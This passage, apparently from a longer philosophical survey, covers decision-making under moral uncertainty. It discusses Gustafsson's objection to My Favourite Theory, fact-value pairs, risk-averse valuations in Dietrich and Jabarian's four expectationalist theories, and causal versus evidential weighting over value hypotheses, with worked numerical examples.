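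The result also applies to several rules other than My Favourite Theory. Each node has two options, and the more credible theory favours going up, so My Favourite Option, the Borda rule and range normalisation all recommend going up at both nodes. So does variance normalisation when it rescales values using only the options available at the time. Gustafsson thinks this happens because, without comparisons across theories, all one can say about node a is that two theories disagree and one is slightly more credible. It's hard to see what a rule could recommend except following the more credible one, and the same reasoning applies at node b.

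No compromise is available in the parliament at either node, so the majority wins and the agent goes up. Bargaining does only slightly better if the disagreement point is the worst value on each theory. It yields a lottery with a 0.6 chance of going up at each node, and the expected value of 3.64 on both theories is still below 4.

Lloyd's contracts don't solve this problem. Before the new argument appears, both agents would gain by agreeing to always go down. But Lloyd holds that the decision-maker shouldn't be bound by out-of-date evidence or credences, so he recalculates every contract as if she had always had her present ones. At node a, the two agents then have nothing to trade and are left with the same lottery.

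#### What a defender can answer

One answer is to choose a plan at the start and stick to it. Before she reads the argument, neither theory recommends a plan of always going up, so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would not choose that plan. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore new moral evidence. He also sees no reason why a plan chosen at one moment should govern her choices at all later ones.

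The Borda rule and the normalisation methods could instead compare all the plans available at the start. The Borda rule would then choose the plan of always going down, which scores 2 if one counts each theory's ranking once, while each mixed plan scores 0. But what she should do at node a would then depend on what she could have done at node b, which she can no longer reach. Comparing all possible options is also difficult, because there may be infinitely many and some theories set no limit on value. The broad form of variance normalisation relies on the agent's prior credences for this comparison, and Gustafsson finds it implausible that those should determine what a conscientious person does now.

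A critic might also question the figure of 0.6 and say that the chance of each kind of news should remain one half whichever theory one supposes to be correct. My Favourite Theory would still do badly, since always going up would then be worth 3. Gustafsson rejects the suggestion because it would also count against expected choiceworthiness in other cases. Suppose the new argument will raise the agent's credence in the favoured theory to ¾. At node a, going up is worth 5 on T1 and 1 on T2, and going down is worth 2 on T1 and 6 on T2. At node b, the values for the two theories are swapped. If the theories' scales match, going up at each node has an expected value of 4, and going down has an expected value of 3. But if the chance of each kind of news is fixed at one half, always going up is worth 3 on each theory and always going down is worth 4. That calculation ignores that a good argument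 is more likely to favour the correct theory.

The new argument affects which options the agent gets, which may seem contrived. In a more realistic version, a fair coin decides instead. If it lands heads, she chooses between an option worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2, and an option worth 6 on both. If it lands tails, she faces the same choice with the theories reversed. My Favourite Theory then has an expected value of 5 + 3ε on each theory, so always taking the option worth 6 is better for any ε below ⅓.

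The defender can reply that a rule should be judged one choice at a time. At node a, the agent thinks T1 more likely, and going up is better according to T1. She can no longer take the other branch, and in this example someone else's argument changed her credences, not anything her own act revealed. On this view, the policy is at fault rather than any particular choice. But she could foresee the loss before she began, and a rule that avoids it without ignoring new evidence is preferable, other things being equal.

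Expected choiceworthiness is such a rule, even with an arbitrary common scale. Suppose the agent multiplies all values on T2 by k before averaging. She goes up at node a only if k is below ½, and up at node b only if k is above 2, so no fixed k makes her go up at both. Variance normalisation based only on the options at hand fails because it in effect sets k to ⅓ at node a and 3 at node b.

Gustafsson admits that this doesn't make any particular exchange rate less arbitrary. He thinks even a universal scale of moral value wouldn't help, because the arguments for utilitarianism support one version no more than another that ranks options the same way but doubles the stakes. The agent would still have to divide her credence between such versions arbitrarily. He concludes that expected choiceworthiness might still be the best approach, as long as she keeps the same exchange rate throughout. He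 leaves open whether it is irrational to divide one's credence between moral theories at all, but grants that this is little help to someone who doesn't know which theory to be certain of.

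## Worlds as pairs of facts and value functions

An agent who is unsure about both the facts and which values are correct needs a single list of possibilities, each specifying both. Separate lists of possible worlds and value hypotheses would leave out the connection between facts and values, which Heloise needed to tell the angel's box from the devil's.

### Building the possibilities

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, make such a list by forming every ordered pair of a non-evaluative state and an evaluative state. A non-evaluative state might include all the physical facts, and an evaluative state might include all the facts about what is good or obligatory. Three non-evaluative states and four evaluative states, for example, make twelve possibilities. Bradley and List wanted to answer David Lewis's argument that a rational agent's desires cannot always match her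 beliefs about what is desirable.

A proposition is a set of these pairs. "Fish feel pain" is the set of all pairs whose facts include fish feeling pain, whatever the value function, so accepting it doesn't rule out any view about value. Bradley and List call such a proposition purely non-evaluative. "All suffering is equally bad" is purely evaluative, because it doesn't rule out any facts. Many ordinary claims are mixed. For example, whether it was bad to drain a pond may depend on both what fish feel and whether their feelings matter.

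*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich and Jabarian 2019) uses pairs (x, v), where x is an outcome and v is a valuation. A valuation is a function that gives every option and every outcome a number, whereas Bradley and List's evaluative states need not be functions. An outcome can include features other than an act's consequences, such as the agent's intentions, so valuations need not be consequentialist. Valuations also include an attitude to risk, because they evaluate gambles as well as outcomes. Two valuations can match on every outcome and still differ on whether a gamble is worth taking.

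Leaving risk aside, let a fact-value pair be (w, v), where w is a descriptive world and v is a function that assigns a number to every such world. The value of the pair is v(w), the number its own value function assigns to its facts. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) discusses a passage in which Lewis asks how good it would be if pain were the only good and everyone were about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He answers that it would be good, because the supposition includes which values are correct. He thinks pain is actually bad, so he has negligible credence in this possibility, but his opinion does not lower its value.

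Decision theory normally keeps beliefs and values separate. In Leonard Savage's classic theory, an agent has credences about states of the world and a utility for each consequence. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that if the states also specified which values were correct, they would determine the utilities, so the theory's credences and utilities would no longer be independent. With fact-value pairs, an agent's opinions about what is valuable become part of her credences.

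### A worked example

Suppose that Nora can drain a pond to make room for a playground, which would leave the fish to suffocate. She is unsure whether fish feel pain and whether animal suffering counts. Her credences in the four combinations are:

| | v₁: only human welfare counts | v₂: animal welfare counts too | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁: fish feel pain | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| w₂: fish don't feel pain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
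| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

The totals are her marginal credences. She has credence 0.4 that fish feel pain and credence 0.4 that animal welfare counts. From the table, her conditional credence that fish feel pain is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 given that animal welfare counts, and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 given that only human welfare counts.

Draining the pond is worth −60 if fish feel pain and animal welfare counts, and 10 in the other three cases. Leaving the pond alone is worth 0 in all four. The expected value of an option is the average value of the pairs, weighted by her credence in each:

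EV(A) = Σ P(w, v) × v(w)

Here w includes what happens if she chooses A. Her choice gives her no evidence about fish or values, so she can use the same credences for both options, and causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on the weights. Draining the pond has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−60) = 3, so she should drain it.

She could reach the same total by taking one value function at a time:

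- v₁: 0.6 × 10 = 6
- v₂: 0.4 × (0.25 × (−60) + 0.75 × 10) = −3

This is Podgorski's repaired formula, so the pairs build his repair in.

### What independence adds

Bradley and List's answer to Lewis uses a further condition, which they call multiplicative decomposability:

P(w, v) = P(w) × P(v)

One assumption is that credences about facts are independent of credences about values. Dietrich and Jabarian build this into their formulas, where the probability of a pair is the probability of the outcome under the chosen option multiplied by the credence in the valuation.

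Independence makes the agent's task much easier. With 1,000 worlds and 10 value functions, she needs 9,999 numbers to specify her credences in every pair. If facts and values are independent, she needs only 1,008, because she can assign credences to worlds and to value functions separately, then multiply them.

For Nora this shortcut gives the wrong answer. Multiplying her totals gives a credence of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in the one bad case, but her actual credence is 0.1. Draining the pond would then have an expected value of 0.84 × 10 + 0.16 × (−60) = −1.2, so she would leave it alone.

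Someone could reasonably arrive at credences like Nora's by updating on a friend's behavior. Suppose she began with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four cases, which made draining the pond worth −7.5. She then learned that her friend Omar, a biologist whose moral judgment she trusts, eats fish. She thinks the chance he would do so is 0.3 if fish feel pain and animal welfare counts, and 0.9 otherwise. Multiplying each 0.25 by the matching chance gives 0.075 for the bad case and 0.225 for each of the others. Dividing by their sum, 0.75, gives the 0.1 and 0.3 in the table.

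At the start, Nora's credences about fish pain and about value were independent of each other. They still violated Bradley and List's condition, because it applies to all the facts, including what Omar eats. She expected him to eat fish with probability 0.9 if v₁ was correct and 0.6 if v₂ was. If she had satisfied the condition, nothing she learned about what anyone did, said or felt could have changed her credence that animal welfare counts. This makes the condition very demanding, and Podgorski argues that people can reasonably revise their moral beliefs in light of testimony or facts about human intuitions. Beliefs about value can also affect beliefs about facts. For example, someone who is sure that a perfectly good and all-powerful being made the world should become more confident that there is intelligent life elsewhere if they become convinced that a variety of intelligent species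 makes a world better.

Learning a mixed proposition can also destroy independence. If Nora had started with a credence of 0.25 in each of the four cases and learned only that draining the pond would not be bad, her credence in each of the three remaining cases would have risen to 1/3. Her credence that fish feel pain would then be 1/3 overall, but 0 given that animal welfare counts.

Bradley and List claim only that independence holds in some cases. That is enough to answer Lewis, who had argued that desire and belief about value could match only in trivial cases. But independence is unsafe to assume as a general rule for choice.

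Rules that don't average can also go wrong. Podgorski considers the principle that an agent ought to do whatever every value hypothesis recommends, given her credences about the facts. If each recommendation is based on Heloise's overall credences about the creatures, even this seemingly safe principle wrongly implies that she should leave the angel's box shut. Basing each recommendation on her credences conditional on that hypothesis solves the problem, and Podgorski would repair My Favourite Theory in the same way.

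### Value functions and levels of goodness

Each of Nora's value functions evaluates every world, including worlds she is sure are not actual. A simpler approach would pair each set of facts with one number for how good that world is. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* describes John Broome's version, which sorts possible worlds by their level of goodness.

In the simpler picture, Nora has credence 0.3 that fish feel pain and draining the pond is worth 10, credence 0.1 that they feel pain and draining it is worth −60, and credence 0.6 that they don't feel pain and draining it is worth 10. The expected value is still 3. Dietrich and Jabarian drop the facts too, which leaves a "value prospect": a 0.9 chance of 10 and a 0.1 chance of −60. Nora needs only this to calculate the option's expected value.

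But the simpler picture leaves out some of what she believes. Its last case merges two of the original four, because v₁ and v₂ agree about draining the pond if fish feel nothing. The remaining numbers therefore don't determine her credence of 0.4 that animal welfare counts. Rules that give each hypothesis a vote or a share of her money can't be applied to this picture, because they require a list of the hypotheses she takes seriously and her credence in each.

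The two pictures also differ in what Nora can influence. She can't affect which value function is correct, but draining the pond may well affect how good the world is. If she wants to hold fixed whatever her act can't change, she can hold the value function fixed but not the level of goodness.

### Are the possibilities possible?

If moral truths are necessary, only one value function could have been correct. At least two of the four cases in Nora's table would then be impossible, whatever fish are like. Many philosophers also hold that values supervene on facts, which means two worlds can't differ in value without differing in some other way. The construction seems to violate this, because it pairs the same facts with different values.

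Bradley and List reply that the pairs are epistemic possibilities, which an agent can't rule out given what she knows. Someone who doesn't know which values are correct has to take several sets of values seriously, even if all but one are in fact impossible. This seems right, and it is how MacAskill and Ord treat the bet on a digit of π. If each v is a function, the pairs also respect a form of supervenience, because each function gives a world exactly one value. The facts then fix the value on every hypothesis, and Nora is unsure only about which hypothesis is correct.

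On this reading, the theory of rationality must, unusually, allow ignorance of necessary moral truths. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, notes that the standard theory assumes agents who believe every logical truth, so one might wonder why moral truths should be treated differently. Podgorski answers that moral truths don't seem to be trivial, formal or merely a matter of concepts, even if they can be known by reflection. He also finds that the main arguments for requiring certainty about morality fail to establish that requirement. Michael Titelbaum, for example, argues that it is irrational to have false beliefs about what rationality requires. But Nora is unsure about value, and dividing her credence between two views does not commit her to a false belief about either.

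Treating worlds as pairs also assumes that uncertainty about values is uncertainty about some kind of fact. Bradley describes a rival view on which uncertainty about values differs in kind from uncertainty about facts. On this view, someone who knows all the facts about rain can still be unsure how desirable it is, and the utility she gives it expresses this uncertainty directly. She need not have a credence in any proposition about how good rain is, so the value functions have nothing to represent. Bradley leaves open which view is correct.

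He also describes a choice between taking up the violin and fencing. Whichever a person chooses, she will probably learn to appreciate the skills it involves, so the choice shapes the tastes by which she will judge it. If v stood for a person's tastes, her act could change which v was correct. The pairs work best for someone like Nora, who thinks the correct values don't depend on her choice.

### What the pairs leave out

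A value function measures how good sets of facts are, not how good it would be for one value function rather than another to be correct. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* explains that the construction includes claims such as "it would be good if it rained tomorrow" but not "it would be good if it were good that it rained tomorrow".

This restriction prevents a kind of self-reference. If every proposition had a matching proposition about its own goodness, a complete description of a possibility would have to include a claim about how good that possibility was. According to *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, a mistaken premise in Lewis's argument comes from such self-evaluating descriptions, and there is no reason why people who believe in facts about goodness must accept these descriptions.

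Still, people seem to prefer some values to others. Bradley and List give the example of a decathlete who is good at the high jump but slow over 100 metres, and who would like athletic merit to depend more on jumping than on sprinting. The pairs can represent this preference, because a value function that favours jumping assigns her performances a higher number. They can't represent the further thought that it would be better in itself if jumping mattered more, whatever anyone's performances were. This limitation matters little for ordinary choices, since no ordinary act determines which values are correct.

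Nora's choice between two options requires only that the value functions have comparable units. The decathlete's preference also depends on where each function's zero is, because it compares the value of the same performances on two different functions.

But the construction doesn't supply those units. If we multiply every value on v₂ by k, the expected value of draining the pond becomes 6 − 3k, so she should drain it only if k is below 2. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that values are comparable across valuations, which they acknowledge is a strong and debatable assumption. Listing several rescaled versions of v₂ as separate possibilities would only bring back Gustafsson's worry about dividing credence among them arbitrarily.

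### Value without theories

Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) suggests a different starting point, which is to represent value *de dicto*, as whatever is in fact valuable. A voter has a *de dicto* desire if she wants the best candidate to win, whoever that is, rather than wanting Smith to win because she likes Smith. Likewise, an agent with *de dicto* values can have a single, settled aim, to bring about as much value as possible, while being unsure what is valuable.

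If each world is a pair (w, v) of facts and a value function, the agent always evaluates worlds with the same function, which assigns v(w) to the pair. Her values are then fixed and all her uncertainty is in her credences, as in Savage's theory. This need not make her a fetishist in Weatherson's sense, because the function can describe how her credences combine into a choice without describing what motivates her.

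The agent also doesn't need to divide her credence among complete moral theories. In the method that *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison* (Aboodi 2022) describes, she divides it among normative hypotheses that aren't theories and chooses the option with the highest expected value. Nora could do this with a credence of 0.1 that draining the pond is worth −60 and 0.9 that it is worth 10, without any view about promises, rights or the value of art. This is more realistic than asking her to consider functions that evaluate every possible world. Carr argues that it also avoids comparisons between theories, since there are no theories to compare.

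Aboodi objects that the difficulty is not specific to theories. Nora still has to justify treating a value of −60 on one hypothesis as six times as far from zero as a value of 10 on another, however little else the hypotheses include. He thinks the method can still work when an agent's uncertainty comes from her own indecisive intuitions and she builds all her hypotheses with the same unit of value. Both of Nora's hypotheses value the playground equally, so she could use that value as her unit and be unsure only how many units of harm the fish would suffer. The method helps much less when someone is torn between maximizing welfare and never breaking a promise, because she may have no such unit.

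## Taking expectations before or after uncertainty is resolved

Nora, who was deciding whether to drain a pond, valued each fact-value pair separately and then averaged, so she never had to put a value on a gamble. She could instead value a risky option as a whole, while still uncertain about the facts, the values, or both. The two methods may give different results if, on some of her value hypotheses, a gamble is worth less than the average value of its possible outcomes. For this reason, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) put the question "Expected value of what?" to people who maximize expected value, in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*.

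This is a separate choice from the one between causal and evidential expectations, which concerns the probabilities themselves.

### Valuations that penalise risk

Let a(x) be the probability of outcome x if the agent chooses option a. A valuation is of von Neumann–Morgenstern type, or vNM type, if every option is worth the average of its outcomes:

v(a) = Σ a(x) × v(x)

If a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, it is linear in probability, so moving one percentage point of probability from a given bad outcome to a given good one always adds the same amount. On a risk-averse valuation, a gamble is worth less than this average. For example, such a valuation might average the square roots of the outcomes' values and then square the result. An even chance of 4 or 0 would then be worth (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0)² = 1 instead of 2.

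Such a valuation need not be irrational, because its ranking of gambles satisfies all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method for deriving numbers from choices between gambles would assign the outcomes 2 and 0 instead of 4 and 0, and the gamble's value would then be exactly the average of those numbers. If value numbers have only the meaning this method gives them, every valuation that satisfies the axioms is of vNM type.

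The economist John Harsanyi took these numbers to measure value itself. Amartya Sen objected that they are only one of infinitely many ways to represent the same ranking, so they need not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Dietrich and Jabarian side with Sen. They add that a theory of choice under evaluative uncertainty should allow for people who are unsure whether Harsanyi or Sen is right, as nearly everyone probably is.

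### Four things to take the expectation of

Dietrich and Jabarian describe four main theories. In each, P(v) is the agent's credence in valuation v, and credences about values are independent of credences about outcomes.

*Standard Expectationalism* averages the value of the option itself:

Σ P(v) × v(a)

Under the expected choiceworthiness rule, the agent supposes that each valuation in turn is correct and judges how good the option is on it, without supposing that she knows the outcome. She then averages across valuations.

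*Ex-Post Expectationalism* averages the value of the final outcome:

Σ a(x) × P(v) × v(x)

Here she supposes that she knows both the outcome and the correct valuation. Nora's calculation and Hedden's formula both have this form. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Making decisions when both morally and empirically uncertain* presents it as an extension of expected choiceworthiness to uncertain facts. If some valuations are risk-averse, however, it is a different rule.

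*Ex-Ante Expectationalism* averages the value of the option's whole value prospect, pₐ:

Σ P(v) × v(pₐ)

This lists the values the option might have, with their probabilities, and combines both kinds of uncertainty.

*Reverse Expectationalism* supposes that the outcome is known but the correct valuation is not:

Σ a(x) × P(v) × v(pₓ)

The prospect pₓ lists the values that outcome x might have, with the agent's credences in the valuations as probabilities.

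The last two theories require each valuation to evaluate a list of value levels, including levels that come from other valuations. To find what a list is worth on a valuation v, the agent looks for an option whose outcomes have those values on v, with the same probabilities, and uses that option's value on v. Dietrich and Jabarian assume that such an option always exists and that all such options are equally good on v.

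| | Agent supposes she knows the correct values | Agent leaves the values open |
|---|---|---|
| **Supposes she knows the outcome** | Ex-Post | Reverse |
| **Leaves the outcome open** | Standard | Ex-Ante |

Standard Expectationalism is therefore already a mixed treatment. It resolves the uncertainty about values before evaluating the option, but not the uncertainty about facts.

### An example in which they disagree

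Dietrich and Jabarian's abstract example could be made concrete as follows. A donor gives equal credence to two valuations, v and v′. On v, rare species are valuable in themselves and historic buildings are not. On v′, the reverse is true. Both valuations are risk-averse in the way described above.

Option 1 is a nature reserve that will certainly save a rare beetle, which is worth 4 on v and 0 on v′. Option 2 is an operation with an even chance of saving a patient's sight. Success is worth 4 on both valuations and failure is worth 0, so the operation is worth 1 on each.

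| | v | v′ | Standard | Ex-Post | Ex-Ante | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1: reserve | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2: operation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Both options give the donor an even chance of producing 4 units of value or none. How much value the reserve produces depends entirely on which values are correct, while how much the operation produces depends entirely on the facts.

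- **Standard:** The reserve scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2, because it involves no risk once she supposes that one valuation is correct. The operation is still a gamble on either valuation, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.
- **Ex-Post:** She evaluates only final outcomes, so neither valuation's dislike of risk has any effect. Each option scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.
- **Ex-Ante:** Both options have the same value prospect, an even chance of 4 or 0. This is worth 1 on each valuation, so each option scores 1.
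- **Reverse:** The reserve has a known outcome of uncertain value, an even chance of 4 or 0, so it scores 1. The operation's outcome is worth 4 for certain if it succeeds and 0 for certain if it fails, so it scores 2.

The choice of theory can change what she should do. Suppose she could instead pay for a treatment certain to be worth 1.5 on both valuations. It scores 1.5 on all four theories. The reserve is then best on the Standard theory, the treatment on the Ex-Ante theory, and the operation on the Reverse theory. The operation ties with the reserve on the Ex-Post theory.

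### When the theories agree

The four theories belong to a larger family. Dietrich and Jabarian divide the fact-value pairs into groups, and the agent supposes she knows only which group contains the true pair. For each group, she works out the option's value prospect and what it is worth on each valuation in the group, then averages using her credences in the pairs. Giving each pair its own group produces the Ex-Post theory, and putting all the pairs in one group produces the Ex-Ante theory. Grouping by valuation produces the Standard theory, and grouping by outcome produces the Reverse theory.

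Many other groupings are possible. The donor might suppose she knows whether the operation succeeds if v is correct but not if v′ is correct. The operation then scores 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all the theories in the family agree about every option if and only if the agent is certain that the correct valuation is of vNM type. If the valuation is of this type, a value prospect is worth its average, so averaging within each group and then across groups gives the same result as averaging everything at once, however she forms the groups.

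For the other direction, suppose that she has some credence in a valuation u that is not of vNM type. Some option a is then worth more or less on u than the average of its outcomes. Take two groupings that differ only in the pairs containing u. One puts all of these pairs in a single group, while the other gives each its own group. The option's scores then differ by:

P(u) × (u(a) − Σ a(x) × u(x))

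In the donor's case, the Standard score of 1 minus the hybrid score of 1.5 is 0.5 × (1 − 2) = −0.5. Neither factor is zero, so the two theories disagree.

### Should risk from values count differently?

The Standard theory penalises the operation for its risk but does not penalise the reserve for its own, even though the donor is certain that risk aversion is correct. The Paris School of Economics, summarising Dietrich and Jabarian's 2018 working paper, *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, describes this as overruling her beliefs about the correct attitude to risk. The working paper conditionally defends the Ex-Ante theory, which respects those beliefs for both kinds of risk. The 2021 version only describes this idea, which it calls risk-impartiality, and leaves its defence to another paper. Jabarian's *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023) still listed that paper as a draft available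 on request.

The analogy between evaluative and descriptive uncertainty is also a reason to treat them alike. MacAskill and colleagues require this, and the expected choiceworthiness rule they defend does it if every valuation is of vNM type, but not in the donor's case. Their example of Sophie, who can't tell whether her doubt about eating chicken is factual or moral, creates a problem here too. If the donor didn't know which kind of uncertainty made an option risky, the Standard theory would score the option at 2 if the uncertainty was evaluative and 1 if it was descriptive. She would have to find out which it was before she could compare the option with a certain 1.5.

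MacAskill and colleagues mention a possible argument for risk neutrality across value hypotheses. Martin Peterson's axioms for expected utility, unlike the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, start with values measured independently of gambles. Choiceworthiness is supposed to be measured this way, so his axioms might support averaging it without any penalty for risk. But if each valuation also measures the value of outcomes independently of gambles, the same reasoning seems to support neutrality to descriptive risk, which would favour the Ex-Post theory over the Standard one.

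A defender of the Standard theory can answer that someone can consistently be averse to descriptive risk but not to evaluative risk. Someone might dislike gambling with patients' health because it is unfair to leave a patient's sight to chance. That reason doesn't apply to the reserve, which will save the beetle whichever valuation is correct. On v, the reserve is certain to succeed, so it seems odd to ask how bad an even chance of its being worthless would be on v.

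This shows that the two attitudes can have different grounds, but the difference leads to violations of the independence axiom, which requires a toss between two equally good options to be as good as either of them. Suppose that the donor could also restore an old chapel, which is worth 0 on v and 4 on v′. The Standard theory gives the chapel 2, the same as the reserve, so she is indifferent between the two projects. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, she faces an even chance of 4 or 0 on each valuation, so the toss scores only 1. She should therefore give up nearly a whole unit of value to avoid the toss.

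The Ex-Post theory avoids this result, since the toss scores 2. But it also scores the operation at 2 and ranks it above the treatment, which is certain to be worth 1.5, although the operation is worse on both valuations. The Reverse theory does the same. The Standard theory can never rank one option above another that is better on every valuation, because it averages each option's own values with fixed weights.

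In this example, the donor can satisfy independence and still respect what the valuations agree about only if she is equally averse to both kinds of risk:

1. The coin toss is worth 1 on each valuation, so it should be exactly as good overall as something that is certain to be worth 1 on both.
2. The reserve and the chapel are equally good overall, so by independence each is as good as the toss.
3. The reserve is therefore worth 1 overall, the same as the operation.

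The Ex-Ante theory gives these scores. But it can go wrong when valuations disagree about risk. Suppose now that v is risk-neutral and v′ is still risk-averse, and the donor again gives them equal credence. Project A has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0 on v and is certain to be worth 1.1 on v′. Project B is certain to be worth 1.9 on v and 1 on v′.

| | On v | On v′ | Whole value prospect on v | Whole value prospect on v′ | Ex-Ante score |
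|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 2 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 1.05 | 1.30 |
| Project B | 1.9 | 1 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.43 |

A is better than B on both valuations, but the Ex-Ante theory ranks B higher. It penalises A for a gamble that exists only if v is correct. The penalty comes from the risk aversion of v′, even though the gamble doesn't matter on v.

Harsanyi's approach avoids both problems when each valuation's ranking satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The agent averages the utilities given by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which for the risk-averse valuations here are the square roots of the values. Dietrich and Jabarian point out that she is then no longer averaging value. She also needs an exchange rate between square roots of value on one valuation and plain values on another, and she can't derive it just from knowing how the values compare.

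Someone who wants a different attitude to evaluative risk must therefore give up a plausible principle. Lloyd's observation that moral mistakes don't average out over repeated choices doesn't support giving it up in favor of the Standard theory, because the observation would support extra caution about evaluative risk, whereas the Standard theory is less cautious about it.

### Nissan-Rozen's objection to averaging

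On a more radical view, evaluative risk has no size that an agent could be averse to. In *Against Moral Hedging*, Nissan-Rozen (2015) presents a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and to a larger family of rules. He suggests that maximizing expected moral value fails because it wrongly assumes that value can be meaningfully compared between moral theories.

If he is right about comparisons, the two kinds of risk differ deeply. The donor could still ask how much worse the operation is than a certain success, because that comparison is within one valuation, but not how large a gamble the reserve is, because that requires comparing its value on v with its value on v′. This would justify treating the two risks differently, but it wouldn't justify the Standard theory, which also averages across valuations.

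The Standard theory requires only comparable units, but the Ex-Ante theory also requires comparable levels. Suppose that the donor adds 4 to every value on v′. The reserve is now worth 4 on both valuations, so its Ex-Ante score is 4. The operation's value prospect becomes a quarter chance of 0, a half chance of 4 and a quarter chance of 8. Its average is 4, so it is worth less than 4 on any risk-averse valuation. The options used to tie on the Ex-Ante theory, but now the reserve scores higher. On the Standard theory, the reserve now scores 4 and the operation 3, so the gap between them is still 1. A sceptic who accepts comparisons of units but not of levels therefore has a reason to prefer the Standard theory, despite its odd treatment of coin tosses.

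One reply to Nissan-Rozen is that a counterexample to a rule doesn't by itself show which of the rule's assumptions is false. Maximizing expected moral value assumes both neutrality to evaluative risk and meaningful comparisons, so someone could reject the neutrality and keep the comparisons. This helps only if the revised rule falls outside the larger family of rules to which his counterexample applies.

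Another reply is that some comparisons seem meaningful. Dietrich and Jabarian think they are easier to justify when valuations are of a similar type. For example, an agent might be certain how valuable every outcome is and unsure only whether risk aversion is correct. She might give equal credence to a risk-neutral valuation, on which the operation is worth 2, and a risk-averse one, on which it is worth 1. The operation then scores 1.5 on both the Standard and Ex-Ante theories. On the Ex-Post and Reverse theories it scores 2 however confident she is that risk aversion is correct, so her only evaluative uncertainty doesn't affect what she should do.

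## Causal and evidential expectations over values

An agent who has decided what to average must still choose the probabilities that weight the average. Causal and evidential decision theorists recommend different probabilities when an act is evidence of something it can't influence, such as the contents of the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. The same question arises about values if an agent's acts can be evidence about which values are correct.

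Suppose from here on that every value hypothesis is neutral about risk, which makes Dietrich and Jabarian's four theories agree. The expected value of an act a is then:

EV(a) = Σ Pₐ(w, v) × v(w)

The sum runs over fact-value pairs, and Pₐ is the agent's credence on the supposition that she performs a. *Supposition and Choice* (Collins 1996) gives a similar formula with a single value function for each agent. Collins argues that causal and evidential decision theorists can both accept this formula because they disagree only about how the agent should revise her credences to accommodate the act. With fact-value pairs, that revision also applies to her credences about values.

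### Uniform and mixed treatments

Let k be a dependency hypothesis, which settles what each available act would lead to. Let v(a, k) be the value that v gives to the world that would result from a if k were true. The agent can influence neither k nor v. If she treats them alike, she has two choices:

- Uniform causal treatment: Σ P(k, v) × v(a, k)
- Uniform evidential treatment: Σ P(k, v given a) × v(a, k)

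She could also mix the two kinds of expectation. One mixed treatment is evidential only for facts, so her credences about values stay the same whichever act she considers. The other is evidential only for values. Philosophers have rarely discussed mixed treatments as such, so most of the cases below are new.

### A moral Newcomb case

Iris has a free afternoon. She can paint a picture of an ancient forest, which will do nobody any good, or help a neighbour mend a fence, which will do 2 units of good. Neither act will affect the forest. She gives equal credence to two value hypotheses. On v₁, the forest is valuable in itself, and its existence is worth 10 units. On v₂, only people's welfare has value. Value functions evaluate whole worlds, so the forest counts on v₁ whatever she does:

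| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Paint the forest | 10 | 0 |
| Help the neighbour | 12 | 2 |

Iris also has good reason to trust her moral sense, which tends to draw her towards things that really are valuable. Her credence in v₁ is 0.9 conditional on painting and 0.1 conditional on helping. She considers the two acts equally likely, so these average to her overall credence of 0.5.

If she holds her credences about values fixed, helping is better:

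- Paint: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5
- Help: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2 = 7

If she weights the value hypotheses evidentially, painting is better:

- Paint: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9
- Help: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3

Yet helping is better than painting under both hypotheses. Evidential weighting therefore violates dominance across value hypotheses, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an option that is worse than another under every value hypothesis. It favours painting because painting would be evidence that the world contains a valuable forest, even though painting wouldn't make the forest valuable.

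Collins borrows a picture from Bas van Fraassen that shows where the two sets of weights come from. The possibilities are regions of a table, and the agent's credence is mud spread over them. Iris's mud lies like this:

| | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Iris paints | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Iris helps | 0.05 | 0.45 |

She supposes evidentially that she paints by removing the probability from the bottom row, where she doesn't paint. The top row keeps its proportions of 0.9 to 0.1. She supposes it causally by imaging, which moves the probability of each possibility in which she doesn't paint to the most similar one in which she does. If the most similar possibility has the same value function, the 0.05 at the bottom left and the 0.45 at the bottom right each move straight up, which gives 0.5 in each top cell.

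Iris is unsure only about values, so her case doesn't distinguish treatments that differ only about facts. Newcomb's problem does. Suppose that its prize money goes to a hospital, and that the agent is unsure how valuable the hospital's work is but knows that her choice is no evidence about that. The four treatments then give four different pairs of recommendations:

| | Newcomb's problem | Iris's afternoon |
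|---|---|---|
| Uniform causal | Take both boxes | Help |
| Evidential for facts only | Take one box | Help |
| Evidential for values only | Take both boxes | Paint |
| Uniform evidential | Take one box | Paint |

### What the usual rule holds fixed

The expected choiceworthiness rule holds values fixed because it uses the same credences in value hypotheses for every option. This is true even if an option's choiceworthiness on each hypothesis is itself an evidential expectation.

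Read literally, the formulas that Hedden and Podgorski give for uncertainty about both facts and values are therefore evidential for facts only, though neither philosopher takes a side between the two decision theories:

| | Weight on hypothesis Tᵢ | Weight on outcome Oⱼ |
|---|---|---|
| Hedden | P(Tᵢ) | P(Oⱼ given A) |
| Podgorski | P(Tᵢ) | P(Oⱼ given A and Tᵢ) |
| Uniform evidential | P(Tᵢ given A) | P(Oⱼ given A and Tᵢ) |

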